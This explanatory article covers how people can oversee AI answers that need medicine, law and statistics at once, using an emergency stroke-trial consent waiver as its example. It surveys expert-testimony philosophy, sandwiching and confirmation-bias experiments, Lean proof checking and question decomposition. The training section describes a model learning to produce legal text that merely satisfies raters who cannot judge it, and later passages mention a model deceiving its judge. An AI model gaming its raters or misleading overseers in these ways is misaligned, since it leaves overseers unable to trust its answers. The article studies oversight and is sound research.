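# Overseeing AI on questions that need expertise from several fields

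## Questions that no single person can judge

Overseeing AI on cross-field questions means judging an AI system's answer when it depends on several fields and no available person knows enough about each. Developers use human judgments to train AI systems, and hospitals, courts and companies use them to decide whether to act on a system's output. When nobody can judge the whole answer, the overseer has to combine the judgments of people who can each assess a part. Research on the problem comes from AI safety, the philosophy of expert testimony and the theory of group decisions.

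Suppose a hospital wants to test a new drug on stroke patients who arrive unconscious and so cannot consent. The hospital asks an AI system whether it may enrol them anyway, and the system answers yes, with several pages of reasons. Somebody has to decide whether that answer is right.

In the United States the answer turns on a regulation, 21 CFR 50.24. It dates from FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996), in which the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that regulates drug trials, described it as a narrow exception to the duty to obtain informed consent. The current wording is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, part of the government's online edition of the federal regulations. The decision belongs to an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, and a licensed physician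 with no other part in the trial must concur. Among other things, the board has to find and document that:

- the patients are in a life-threatening situation, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- valid scientific evidence, possibly from a randomised placebo-controlled trial, is necessary to find out whether the treatment is safe and effective;
- the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, doctors must give the drug before a legally authorised representative could feasibly consent, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance;
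- animal and other preclinical studies support a prospect of direct benefit to the patients, and the risks are reasonable in view of their condition and of standard therapy;
- the trial could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- the plan defines the therapeutic window (the time within which the treatment can work) from scientific evidence, and the investigator commits to trying to reach a representative within it.

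The trial also requires consultation with the communities the patients will come from, public disclosure before and after it, and an independent committee to monitor the data. Some of the conditions are medical, some legal and some statistical, and the consultation is arguably none of these. If any condition fails, the AI system's "yes" is wrong, however good the rest of its answer is.

### What a judge can fail to know

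Here, a judge is a person whose verdict on all or part of an answer helps to train, evaluate or approve an AI system. A judge can fall short on the stroke trial in three ways, some easier to fix than others.

The mildest kind of ignorance is not knowing a field's facts. A lawyer on the review board can't tell whether the animal studies support a benefit, but she knows she can't, and she can ask a neurologist.

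The problem is worse when reviewers don't know that a field is relevant. The condition that the trial "could not practicably be carried out without the waiver" is in large part a statistical claim, though it reads like an administrative formality. It depends on how many stroke patients arrive able to consent, how long a trial of only those patients would take, and whether its results would apply to unconscious patients. A neurologist and a lawyer could both accept the claim without realizing that they needed a statistician.

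The same thing happens inside a single field. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* warns that the rules on consent appear to conflict, because the Common Rule, the general federal policy on research with human subjects, permits a waiver only for research of minimal risk. A judge who knew the Common Rule but not the FDA's exception would reject the AI system's advice even if it were right. A parallel federal waiver covers emergency research outside the FDA's authority. As UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes, that waiver excludes pregnant women and prisoners, while the FDA's regulation has no such restriction. A judge who knew only the FDA's regulation would not think to ask which of the two governs the trial, and so could accept advice that was wrong.

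Specialists may also not know how their fields bear on each other. The neurologist knows how soon after a stroke the drug must be given, and the lawyer knows who counts as an authorised representative and what that person's consent requires. Both kinds of knowledge are needed to judge the condition that the drug must be given before consent is feasible. Suppose the drug works for up to six hours and the hospital usually reaches a relative within two. The condition then looks doubtful for many patients, yet neither specialist has made a mistake or has any reason, from their own field alone, to object.

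This last gap most clearly separates a cross-field question from one that is merely hard. Whether the animal studies are good enough may be a very hard question, but the remedy is a better neurologist, or more time for the same one. No amount of expertise in neurology is enough to judge the trial as a whole. Whether a question is cross-field depends on who is available as well as on the subject. A hospital that employed a stroke physician with a law degree and solid training in trial statistics might not face a cross-field question at all.

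### Why such people are rare

Few people know several fields well enough to judge questions that span them, and some evidence suggests such people are getting rarer. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Jones (2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. Each generation of innovators therefore has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Innovators can study for longer, or they can specialize more narrowly and work with others who know the rest.

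Jones found signs of both in US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, with an upward trend in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade. As a measure of specialisation, Jones used the chance that an inventor who patents alone would switch technological fields for the next patent, which fell by about 6% a decade. Teams were also larger where an invention built on a deeper tree of earlier patents. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for patents on amusement devices. In another abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), Jones reports that the mean age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors produced their noted work rose by 6 years over the 20th century.

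Research papers show the same trend. Between the mid-1950s and 2000, the average number of authors on a science paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, and the share of social-science papers with more than one author rose from 17.5% to 51.5%. In mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. Expensive equipment can explain big teams in a physics laboratory, but it hardly explains the increase in mathematics. Cheaper communication and changing habits of authorship may explain part of the overall trend.

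Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample. The specialisation measure stops in 1993 and leaves out everyone who invents in a team. More importantly, all of these figures concern people who make things, and judging is often easier than making. For example, people who could not design a bridge can still tell that one has collapsed. The trend therefore shows that each person knows a shrinking share of what there is to know, but not how often judging takes more than one person, which depends on whether people can assess work that they could not have done.

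### Relying on experts one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks what entitles people to the many beliefs for which they hold no evidence themselves. He argues that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it, even if she cannot carry out the expert's inquiry, weigh the evidence or understand it. If this did not count as rational, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

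Hardwig argues that a layperson who knows less about a subject than an expert should not make up her own mind about it. She may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. If she asks a second expert about the first, she depends on the second expert too. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on each other in this way but rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the proposition itself. The dispute matters little for oversight, because on either view her confidence can be no more reliable than the expert's work.

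Experts are in the same position with one another. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analysed it. Many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

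Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people, which fits the hospital rather well. A neurologist knows that the drug works only within a short window. A statistician knows that the trial cannot recruit enough patients without the waiver. A third person trusts the neurologist about the window and knows that consent from a representative is not feasible if the window is that short. A fourth trusts the statistician and the third person, and knows that these findings make the enrolment lawful if the other conditions also hold. The hospital's director trusts the fourth. Hardwig thinks that either somebody in such a chain must count as knowing the conclusion, or the group knows it although no member does.

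The middle of the chain matters most to an overseer. The third and fourth people link other people's facts, so the chain works only if someone has already worked out how the fields connect and the fourth person's list of conditions is complete. Hardwig assumes both, which is reasonable for his purpose, but in the stroke trial these assumptions are the most likely to fail.

Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more for a layperson than for peers, who can test the argument itself and will catch a biased colleague. But Hardwig offers little help when experts disagree and ranking them doesn't settle the matter. He says the layperson should then suspend belief or, if she cannot, accept that her choice has no rational basis.

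Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He asks whether a novice can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert herself, and he lists five kinds of evidence she might use.

She can listen to their arguments, but most of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot judge whether they are true. Nor can she judge how strongly they support the conclusion. She can still observe how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman regards quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

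A novice faced with disagreeing experts can count how many other experts take each side. Goldman objects that a guru and a thousand slavish followers amount to only one opinion, and that a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but argues that the principle behind Goldman's objection, which Coady calls the non-independence principle, is not true in general. The number of experts on each side may therefore be better evidence than Goldman allows, though a novice still needs some idea of how those experts came to agree.

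Credentials and ratings from other experts are the third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as an indirect form of agreement, since the people who certify an expert check for methods and beliefs they already share. Credentials and ratings therefore have the same problem as counting how many experts agree. They also cover only one field at a time, so a medical licence is no evidence of skill in reading a federal regulation.

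The fourth is evidence of interests and biases, which is much the same kind of evidence that Hardwig allowed. It is more useful for discounting an expert than for trusting one, because a disinterested person can still be wrong. If both experts have a stake, as the sponsor's physician and the hospital's lawyer might, it may not show which one to believe.

Track records, the last item, look the most promising. Goldman notes that a novice may later be able to check some statements she cannot check now, and an expert she has often seen proved right has earned some trust. But this requires enough past questions of the same kind with visible outcomes. A weather forecaster gets one every day, while a person who judges whether consent waivers are lawful gets very few. A board that wrongly approves a trial may never learn of its mistake.

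The list therefore gives a novice some help, but not much on the questions where she needs it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for dropping Goldman's problem altogether. A panel of specialists faces the same difficulty, because each member is an expert on one part of the answer and a novice about the other members' parts.

### Training on judgements that cover only part of the answer

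All this would matter for any complicated advice, but it matters more for AI systems because human judgement also shapes the systems. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to imitate good answers, often ones that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. A third method replaces the human rater with an automatic check, such as running a program or comparing a result with a known solution. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that all these methods need people who can judge reliably or can design a check that does. They expect future models to take on problems "too cross-disciplinary for any single human to verify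 comprehensively", even where a specialist can still rule out a wrong option.

Suppose a neurologist rates a model's answers about emergency trials. She rewards sound medicine, along with any accompanying legal section that reads well. Over thousands of ratings, the model learns to write legal sections that satisfy neurologists. This is worse than a missed error because the training has actively favoured it. The incentive follows directly from the method, though the size of its effect in practice is an empirical question.

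A model that covers every field makes it harder to notice when a question needs expertise from several of them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, observed that language models of the GPT-3 generation had already memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of dated and debunked material. Later models know much more. A human adviser who meets a legal question beyond their competence will usually refer the hospital to a lawyer, and the hospital learns from the referral that law is relevant. An AI system can write about medicine, law and statistics with equal fluency, so readers can't tell from the style where its knowledge runs out.

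Goldman's evidence is therefore weaker here. A language model can easily produce smooth replies. Ten copies of one model that all agree are much like the guru and his followers. A long track record on questions with known answers is easy to collect, but it may not carry over to questions where nobody has an answer to compare with. An overseer also can't just defer to the system as the superior expert, in the way Hardwig describes, because she still has to establish whether it deserves that trust.

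Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot fully judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues add that the supervision should stay reliable as systems reach and pass broadly human-level performance. In their proposed experimental design, non-experts try to get good work out of a model, and experts who have all the necessary knowledge check the result at the end. A cross-field question has no such expert, because the necessary knowledge is spread across several people.

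The obvious response is decomposition, which means dividing the question into sub-questions whose answers together settle it and giving each one to a specialist, a judge competent in one of the fields involved. The stroke trial seems well suited to this, since the regulation is already a list. Decomposition works well when a judge lacks a field's facts. It helps less with the other two gaps, because whoever writes the sub-questions has to know which fields are relevant, and somebody still has to see that six hours for the drug and two hours for the relative together create a problem.

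## When one judge with AI help is enough

A panel of specialists is slow and expensive, so an overseer should first find out whether one judge would do. She can ask three questions, in this order:

1. Can somebody check the result directly, by running it or by having a computer verify a formal proof?
2. If not, is there an available person trained in all the fields that the answer depends on?
3. If not, can an AI assistant lift one generalist to the level that the question requires?

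If the answer to all three questions is no, the overseer needs several judges. The questions are ordered by how much trust each option requires. A direct check requires little, while a generalist with AI help has to trust an AI system about most of what she doesn't know herself. The overseer can also ask these questions about parts of an answer, then check one claim by computer and send the rest to people.

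### Checking the result directly

Someone who can't read code can still run a program and check whether its output is right, but only for the cases she tries. Mathematics allows a stronger check, as a recent release shows.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Human referees can't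 check manuscripts as fast as the model can produce them.

OpenAI also published proofs in Lean for many results, including about 42% of the main ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. A sign error that broke a step would make the check fail. The reader doesn't have to know the field or trust whoever wrote the proof.

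Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem. Suppose a theorem concerns all numbers with a certain property, and the person who translated it into Lean defined the property so strictly that no number has it. Lean will accept a proof, and the proof will be valid, but it won't apply to any number. Only a mathematician who knows what the theorem was supposed to mean can notice this.

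A related issue arose after OpenAI said in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the computer check was sound but covered a different proof from the one in the paper.

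Comparing a Lean statement with the mathematics takes someone who knows both Lean and the field, so it is itself a small cross-field problem. But it is a much smaller job than checking the proof. A statement and its definitions may fill a few pages, whereas OpenAI's unpublished proof about Yang-Mills theory, a part of quantum physics, runs to 1,147 pages. People also have to take responsibility for the translation. With an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that its staff had helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

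Lean also cannot check whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his specialty. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Few parts of the stroke trial can be checked this way. A statistician can simulate how long recruitment would take without the consent waiver, though the simulation is only as accurate as the numbers that go into it. The hospital can look up how quickly it has reached relatives in the past. But nobody can write a formal statement of "reasonable" risk that a lawyer and a neurologist would both accept.

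### Finding one person who knows enough

People with training in every relevant field are rare, but looking for one costs less than building a panel. People's abilities also vary more than their job titles suggest. Bowman and colleagues tested two groups of five people on hard questions. Without help, one person in each group far outscored the other four, with 84% against an average of 57% on exam questions and 89% against 49% on timed reading questions. The researchers attributed this to unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading, though they could not entirely rule out cheating.

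An overseer who finds a candidate should therefore test her on questions with known answers, preferably ones that involve all the fields at once. Even a good candidate probably knows each field less deeply than a specialist does, and nobody else can notice her mistakes. In the stroke trial she could only vet the AI system's advice, because the regulation leaves the decision to the review board.

### Giving a generalist an AI assistant

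The third question is the hardest to answer, because an assisted judge may feel competent without being so. Researchers can test whether the judge is competent by using the design that Bowman and colleagues adopted, in which non-experts work with a model and experts check the result at the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the model has to be more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts are not allowed to get help from the experts or use anything the experts have written. If the non-experts do badly, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert is available to catch mistakes.

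Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. The researchers left out the two exceptional participants because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply.

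On the exam questions, unaided participants averaged 57%, the model scored 66% with the best prompting method, and participants using the model averaged 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts were 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the stories. The model was far weaker than current systems, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it encouraged the idea that people could oversee a model simply by questioning it.

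Participants, however, saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer never does. Access to the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. Their combined vote was wrong on about one in five of the exam questions where it reached the highest possible confidence.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* and found a less impressive explanation for the exam results. In the 2026 conference version, they report that participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest among people who had not consulted the model. This fits a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says. The story questions showed no such pattern.

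A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could help. Suppose participants knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed the rest from four options. They would score 57%, as they did unaided. Now suppose they instead accepted the model's answer to every question they didn't know, and the model was right 57% of the time, which was its score when asked the questions directly. They would score about 76%, almost exactly what the assisted participants achieved. The match may be partly luck, since people don't know precisely what they know. But participants could have improved this much without catching any of the model's mistakes, and the strategy no longer beats the model alone once the model knows everything the person knows.

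Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions that most participants could not answer from what they already knew. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (surgery, in the second experiment) and Lojban, an artificial language very few people speak. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose them so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

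In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting with a GPT-3.5 model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a single round of debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it on the web. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to look into. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

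| Experiment | What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | No help | 55% |
| First | Chat with the model | 69% |
| First | Chat, plus arguments for both answers | 73% |
| First | *Model alone* | *75%* |
| Second | Web research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Second | Model's answer and web research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus suggested research questions | 73% |
| Second | *Model alone* | *75%* |

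Neither form of extra help gave a significant overall advantage, and no group did better than it would have by accepting every answer the model gave. In the first experiment, people who only chatted with the model did significantly worse than if they had accepted every answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method did better than judges who only read a frontier model's case for its preferred answer.

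The experiments used simple methods, fairly old models and judges who weren't experts, and each question belonged to a single field. They therefore show how hard it is to make up for missing facts, which should be the easiest of the three gaps to fill.

### Why unnoticed errors are the hard case

A little algebra shows what an assisted judge has to achieve. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the judge corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. With two possible answers, her accuracy is

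*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A judge who reviews a model's answers does better than accepting them all only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, where *a* is the probability that the model is right, *c* is the probability that she corrects a wrong answer, and *f* is the probability that she rejects a right one. As the model improves, a judge of the same skill becomes harder to justify. If the model is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than nineteen times as likely.

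The participants in the first experiment fell short of this. Each faced one question that the model initially answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 (about 38%) got it right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Since they corrected 38% of its errors, they needed to reject fewer than 13% of its right answers.

Many of those who succeeded did so by getting the model to contradict itself. But in 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one before the experiment. Neither helps much when the model is consistently wrong or is trying to deceive the judge.

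More research doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the second experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong and even in the group offered a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. Recchia and colleagues quote one participant who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

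Better presentation may have the same weakness. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made while browsing the web. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The sample is very small, but the finding fits the results of the larger experiments.

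An assistant helps most when the judge knows what she is missing and can recognise a good answer. A lawyer who asks what a therapeutic window is will probably get a sound explanation, and she can check it in a textbook. But if the assistant never mentions that the waiver depends on a recruitment estimate, she won't know to look it up. The assistant might well notice that a six-hour window and a two-hour wait for relatives create a problem, since it knows something about both, but if it doesn't, its answer will look just as complete to her.

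### Choosing for the stroke trial

An overseer could measure whether an AI assistant improves her generalist's judgments enough by comparing the generalist alone, the assistant alone and the two together on questions with trusted answers. For cross-field questions, a panel would usually have to supply those answers first. This effort makes sense for a hospital that expects hundreds of similar questions, but hardly for one that has a single trial to approve.

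Overall accuracy may also be the wrong standard. In the first experiment, people who read arguments for both answers did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although their overall score was not significantly higher. If a generalist's doubts send an answer to a specialist instead of overturning it, her false alarms take some time and money but don't make the decision worse. She can therefore be useful as a filter before she is reliable enough to approve a trial, though the errors she misses will still get through.

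| Option for the stroke trial | What it costs | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Check directly, by simulating recruitment and looking up how fast the hospital reaches relatives | Good records and some of a statistician's time | Whether the simulation's inputs are right, and every condition that calls for judgement |
| Find one person trained in medicine, law and trial statistics | A search that may fail, and a high fee | That person's own mistakes and blind spots |
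| Give one generalist an AI assistant | A few days of one person's time, plus a test on known cases | Whatever the assistant gets wrong or omits without her noticing |
| Convene a panel of specialists | Several experts' time, and someone to divide up the question | How the medical, legal and statistical findings affect each other, unless somebody has that job |

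## How to break a cross-field question into parts

Before a panel can judge the stroke trial, somebody has to divide the question into sub-questions, ideally ones that a single judge can answer. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. State what would settle the question. The hospital may enrol unconscious patients if every condition in the governing rules holds and no other serious objection remains. Where no rule supplies a list, the person dividing the question has to write one, in the form "the answer is right if A, B and C are true".
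2. List the conditions, and say whether all of them must hold or whether one is enough.
3. Mark the field that each condition needs, by asking what a person would have to know to notice a wrong answer. The wording alone can mislead, as it does with "practicably".
4. Split each condition until one judge can answer each part, then stop. Every further part takes time and gives somebody another chance to make a mistake.
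5. Write down what each judge may assume from the others, such as a number that one specialist supplies and another uses.
6. Look for what is missing, by asking how the final answer could be wrong even if every part were right.

Breaking the question into parts once is rarely enough, because an expert's answer can change the list of conditions. A neurologist might report that the drug works for six hours after one type of stroke and for three after another. Several conditions would then need a separate answer for each group of patients.

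### What to divide by

The regulation already divides the question of whether the stroke trial is lawful into legal conditions. This makes it clear how to combine the answers, since the trial is lawful only if all the conditions hold. But drafters write conditions for legal reasons, so a single condition may need expertise from two fields, and a single fact may matter to several conditions. For example, the therapeutic window affects whether consent is feasible, how long the investigator must look for a representative, and how long she must look for other relatives. If different people answer those parts, they may assume different windows.

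A second method is to divide by factual claim. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate thinking, described it in a 2019 talk. Someone who asks whether to have laser eye surgery can't judge between two plausible answers, one warning of complications and the other promising savings over ten years, but she can check which factors the latest clinical trial mentions. She can ask whether each claim in an argument is true and, if so, whether it supports or refutes the conclusion. Most claims belong to one field, so they are easy to assign. The weakness is that this method misses what an answer leaves out. If the AI system never mentions recruitment, no statistician will be asked to check it.

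An overseer can also divide a question by step of reasoning, so that each judge takes the earlier steps as given and checks only whether the next one follows. This works very well in mathematics, where a reader with school algebra can confirm that *x*² + *x* + 1 equals (*x* + ½)² + ¾ without understanding the proof that uses it. Arguments about hospitals are looser, and a word can change its meaning between steps. A neurologist may write that "a representative usually arrives within two hours" and mean any relative, while the lawyer's next step uses "representative" to mean a person with legal authority to consent. The judges can miss this change because each step looks fine on its own.

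The easiest method is to give each specialist one section of a document. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that when a document is too long for one person to read, such as a hundred-page design, someone who hasn't read it all may still be able to divide a question about its largest risks. They can then pass the parts down to be divided again, until each depends on a few isolated facts. The main danger is that sections may contradict each other. For example, a protocol's medical chapter might allow enrolment for six hours while its consent chapter describes a four-hour search for relatives, and someone who read only one of the chapters would see nothing wrong.

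A question like the one about the stroke trial is best broken into the conditions its answer depends on. The claims in the AI system's answer can then be listed under the conditions they support. Any condition with no claims under it deserves attention.

### The stroke trial, divided

The table below applies the procedure to the trial, following the regulation's text in the eCFR. It includes some duties outside the main list of findings. For example, the sponsor must file a separate application with the FDA even if it already has one for the same drug, and somebody must tell patients or their relatives about the enrolment as soon as feasible.

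| Sub-question | Who judges it | What they may assume from others |
|---|---|---|
| Which federal rules govern the trial? | Lawyer | Who funds the trial, where it runs and which patients it admits |
| Are the patients in a life-threatening situation that requires treatment? | Neurologist | The protocol's definition of an eligible patient |
| How well do existing treatments work for these patients, and how good is the evidence? | Neurologist | The same definition |
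| Are existing treatments therefore "unproven or unsatisfactory"? | Lawyer and neurologist | The figures on existing treatments |
| Is a new trial necessary to find out whether the drug is safe and effective? | Statistician | The neurologist's summary of earlier studies |
| Will the patients' condition leave them unable to consent? | Neurologist | The lawyer's account of what valid consent requires |
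| How does the drug's likely benefit change with time since the stroke? | Neurologist | Nothing |
| How often does the hospital reach an authorised representative, and how fast? | Statistician | The lawyer's definition of a representative, and the hospital's records |
| Must doctors give the drug before a representative could feasibly consent? | Lawyer and neurologist | The drug's benefit over time, and the contact times |
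| Is there a reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance? | Neurologist | The lawyer's examples of what counts as reasonable |
| Do animal and other preclinical studies support a direct benefit? | Neurologist | The dose and timing in the protocol |
| Are the risks reasonable, given the patients' condition and the standard therapy? | Neurologist and ethicist | The figures on existing treatments, and the preclinical results |
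| How long would the trial take with the waiver, and how long without it? | Statistician | The share of patients who could consent, and the smallest benefit worth detecting |
| Would results from patients who can consent apply to those who cannot? | Neurologist and statistician | How the two groups differ in age and severity |
| Is it therefore true that the trial "could not practicably be carried out" without the waiver? | Lawyer and statistician | The two durations, and whether the results would carry over |
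| Does the plan define the window and commit the investigator to seeking a representative within it or, failing that, another family member who may object? | Lawyer | The neurologist's window |
| Do the consent documents and the plan for informing people afterwards meet the rules? | Lawyer | The neurologist's confirmation that the documents describe the risks correctly |
| Did the consultation reach the communities the patients will come from, and will the public disclosures reach them too? | Community representative | Where the hospital's stroke patients live |
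| Is the data monitoring committee independent, and has the sponsor filed the separate application? | Lawyer | The committee members' ties to the sponsor |
| Does any other ethical concern count against the trial? | The whole panel | All the answers above |

The last column makes the table more useful than a plain checklist. Suppose the trial needs 600 patients, and the participating hospitals see 300 eligible patients a year, of whom 30 could consent. Recruitment could take two years with the waiver but would take twenty without it, and a lawyer would probably agree that a twenty-year recruitment period is impracticable.

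But the figure of 600 depends on the smallest benefit the trial must be able to detect. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of that benefit. If the neurologist says that only a benefit twice as large would matter to patients, about 150 patients are enough, and recruitment without the waiver takes five years. The legal condition then looks doubtful. The neurologist's medical opinion affected the legal question through the sample-size calculation, and she may never learn that it did. If the assumption is written down, the lawyer can at least ask how firm it is.

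### Sub-questions that need two fields at once

Five of the twenty sub-questions need two specialists together. These are joint sub-questions, and splitting them further doesn't remove the problem.

The sub-question about the word "unsatisfactory" can be split into what the figures are and whether they fit the word, but the second part still needs both medical and legal expertise. Suppose an existing treatment lets 30% of the patients who receive it in time live independently, but only one patient in ten arrives early enough. The neurologist can establish both figures. Whether the treatment is unsatisfactory also depends on how bad the results have to be, and on whether the regulation refers to results for treated patients or for stroke patients in general. A lawyer can study the regulation's purpose and earlier approvals, but she needs some medical knowledge to tell which earlier cases resemble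 this one.

The question about the window has the same structure. "Six hours" may be an incomplete medical answer, because a drug may help far more patients in the first hour than in the fifth. If so, the drug can still work after a two-hour wait for a relative, but fewer patients will recover. Whether doctors "must" give it sooner then depends on whether the regulation's standard is that the drug works at all or that it works well. In the table, the neurologist therefore has to describe how the benefit changes over time instead of giving a single number.

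An overseer can handle joint sub-questions in three ways.

One specialist can write a brief for the other, who then decides. The neurologist might explain the existing treatments in two pages of plain language, and the lawyer would apply the legal term. This is quick and leaves one person clearly responsible, but the neurologist has to choose which facts to include without knowing which ones matter legally. It helps if the lawyer writes down the legal test first and can send questions back. When the legal test is easier to explain than the medicine, the lawyer should write the brief and the neurologist should decide.

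Two specialists can instead make a paired judgement by working through the sub-question together and signing a single answer. The regulation requires the independent physician's concurrence, which comes close to this. It gives the physician a veto but doesn't guarantee that anyone has connected the medicine with the law. Two people can easily sign one answer after each has checked only half of it. An overseer can guard against this by asking each to explain the other's half.

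The remaining option is a stated range of cases. Before anyone looks at this trial, the lawyer and the neurologist agree on where the word clearly applies and where it clearly doesn't. They might decide that existing treatments are unsatisfactory if fewer than one in five eligible patients recovers and satisfactory if more than half do, and that they would discuss anything in between. The neurologist can then classify most cases without the lawyer. These thresholds are invented, and real regulations rarely justify such precise ones. A range also fails when a case differs in a way nobody foresaw, such as a treatment that works very well but reaches few patients.

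A paired judgement is worth the effort for a single trial. But a developer who needs verdicts on thousands of AI answers can't assign two specialists to each one, so it is more practical to use stated ranges and send only the cases in the middle to a pair.

### Whether every judgement divides into small ones

Joint sub-questions raise a more general doubt about how far questions can be divided. Some AI safety researchers have hoped they can be divided very far. If people could build any judgement out of small ones, an overseer could check even very advanced work by having enough judges each check a small part.

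Factored cognition means breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by people who don't know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy could also call on 100 copies, 10,000 more people would be working on your question, and you could add further levels. It is an open question which tasks would stay out of reach however many levels you added. Ought later tested versions of the idea with human participants.

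Iterated amplification turns the thought experiment into a method for training an AI system. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(*X*) for a human expert *H* who works with several copies of an AI system *X*. Training repeats a cycle:

1. *H* receives a question and asks a useful sub-question.
2. A copy of *X* answers it, and *H* asks further sub-questions in the light of the replies.
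3. *H* combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* learns to produce that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

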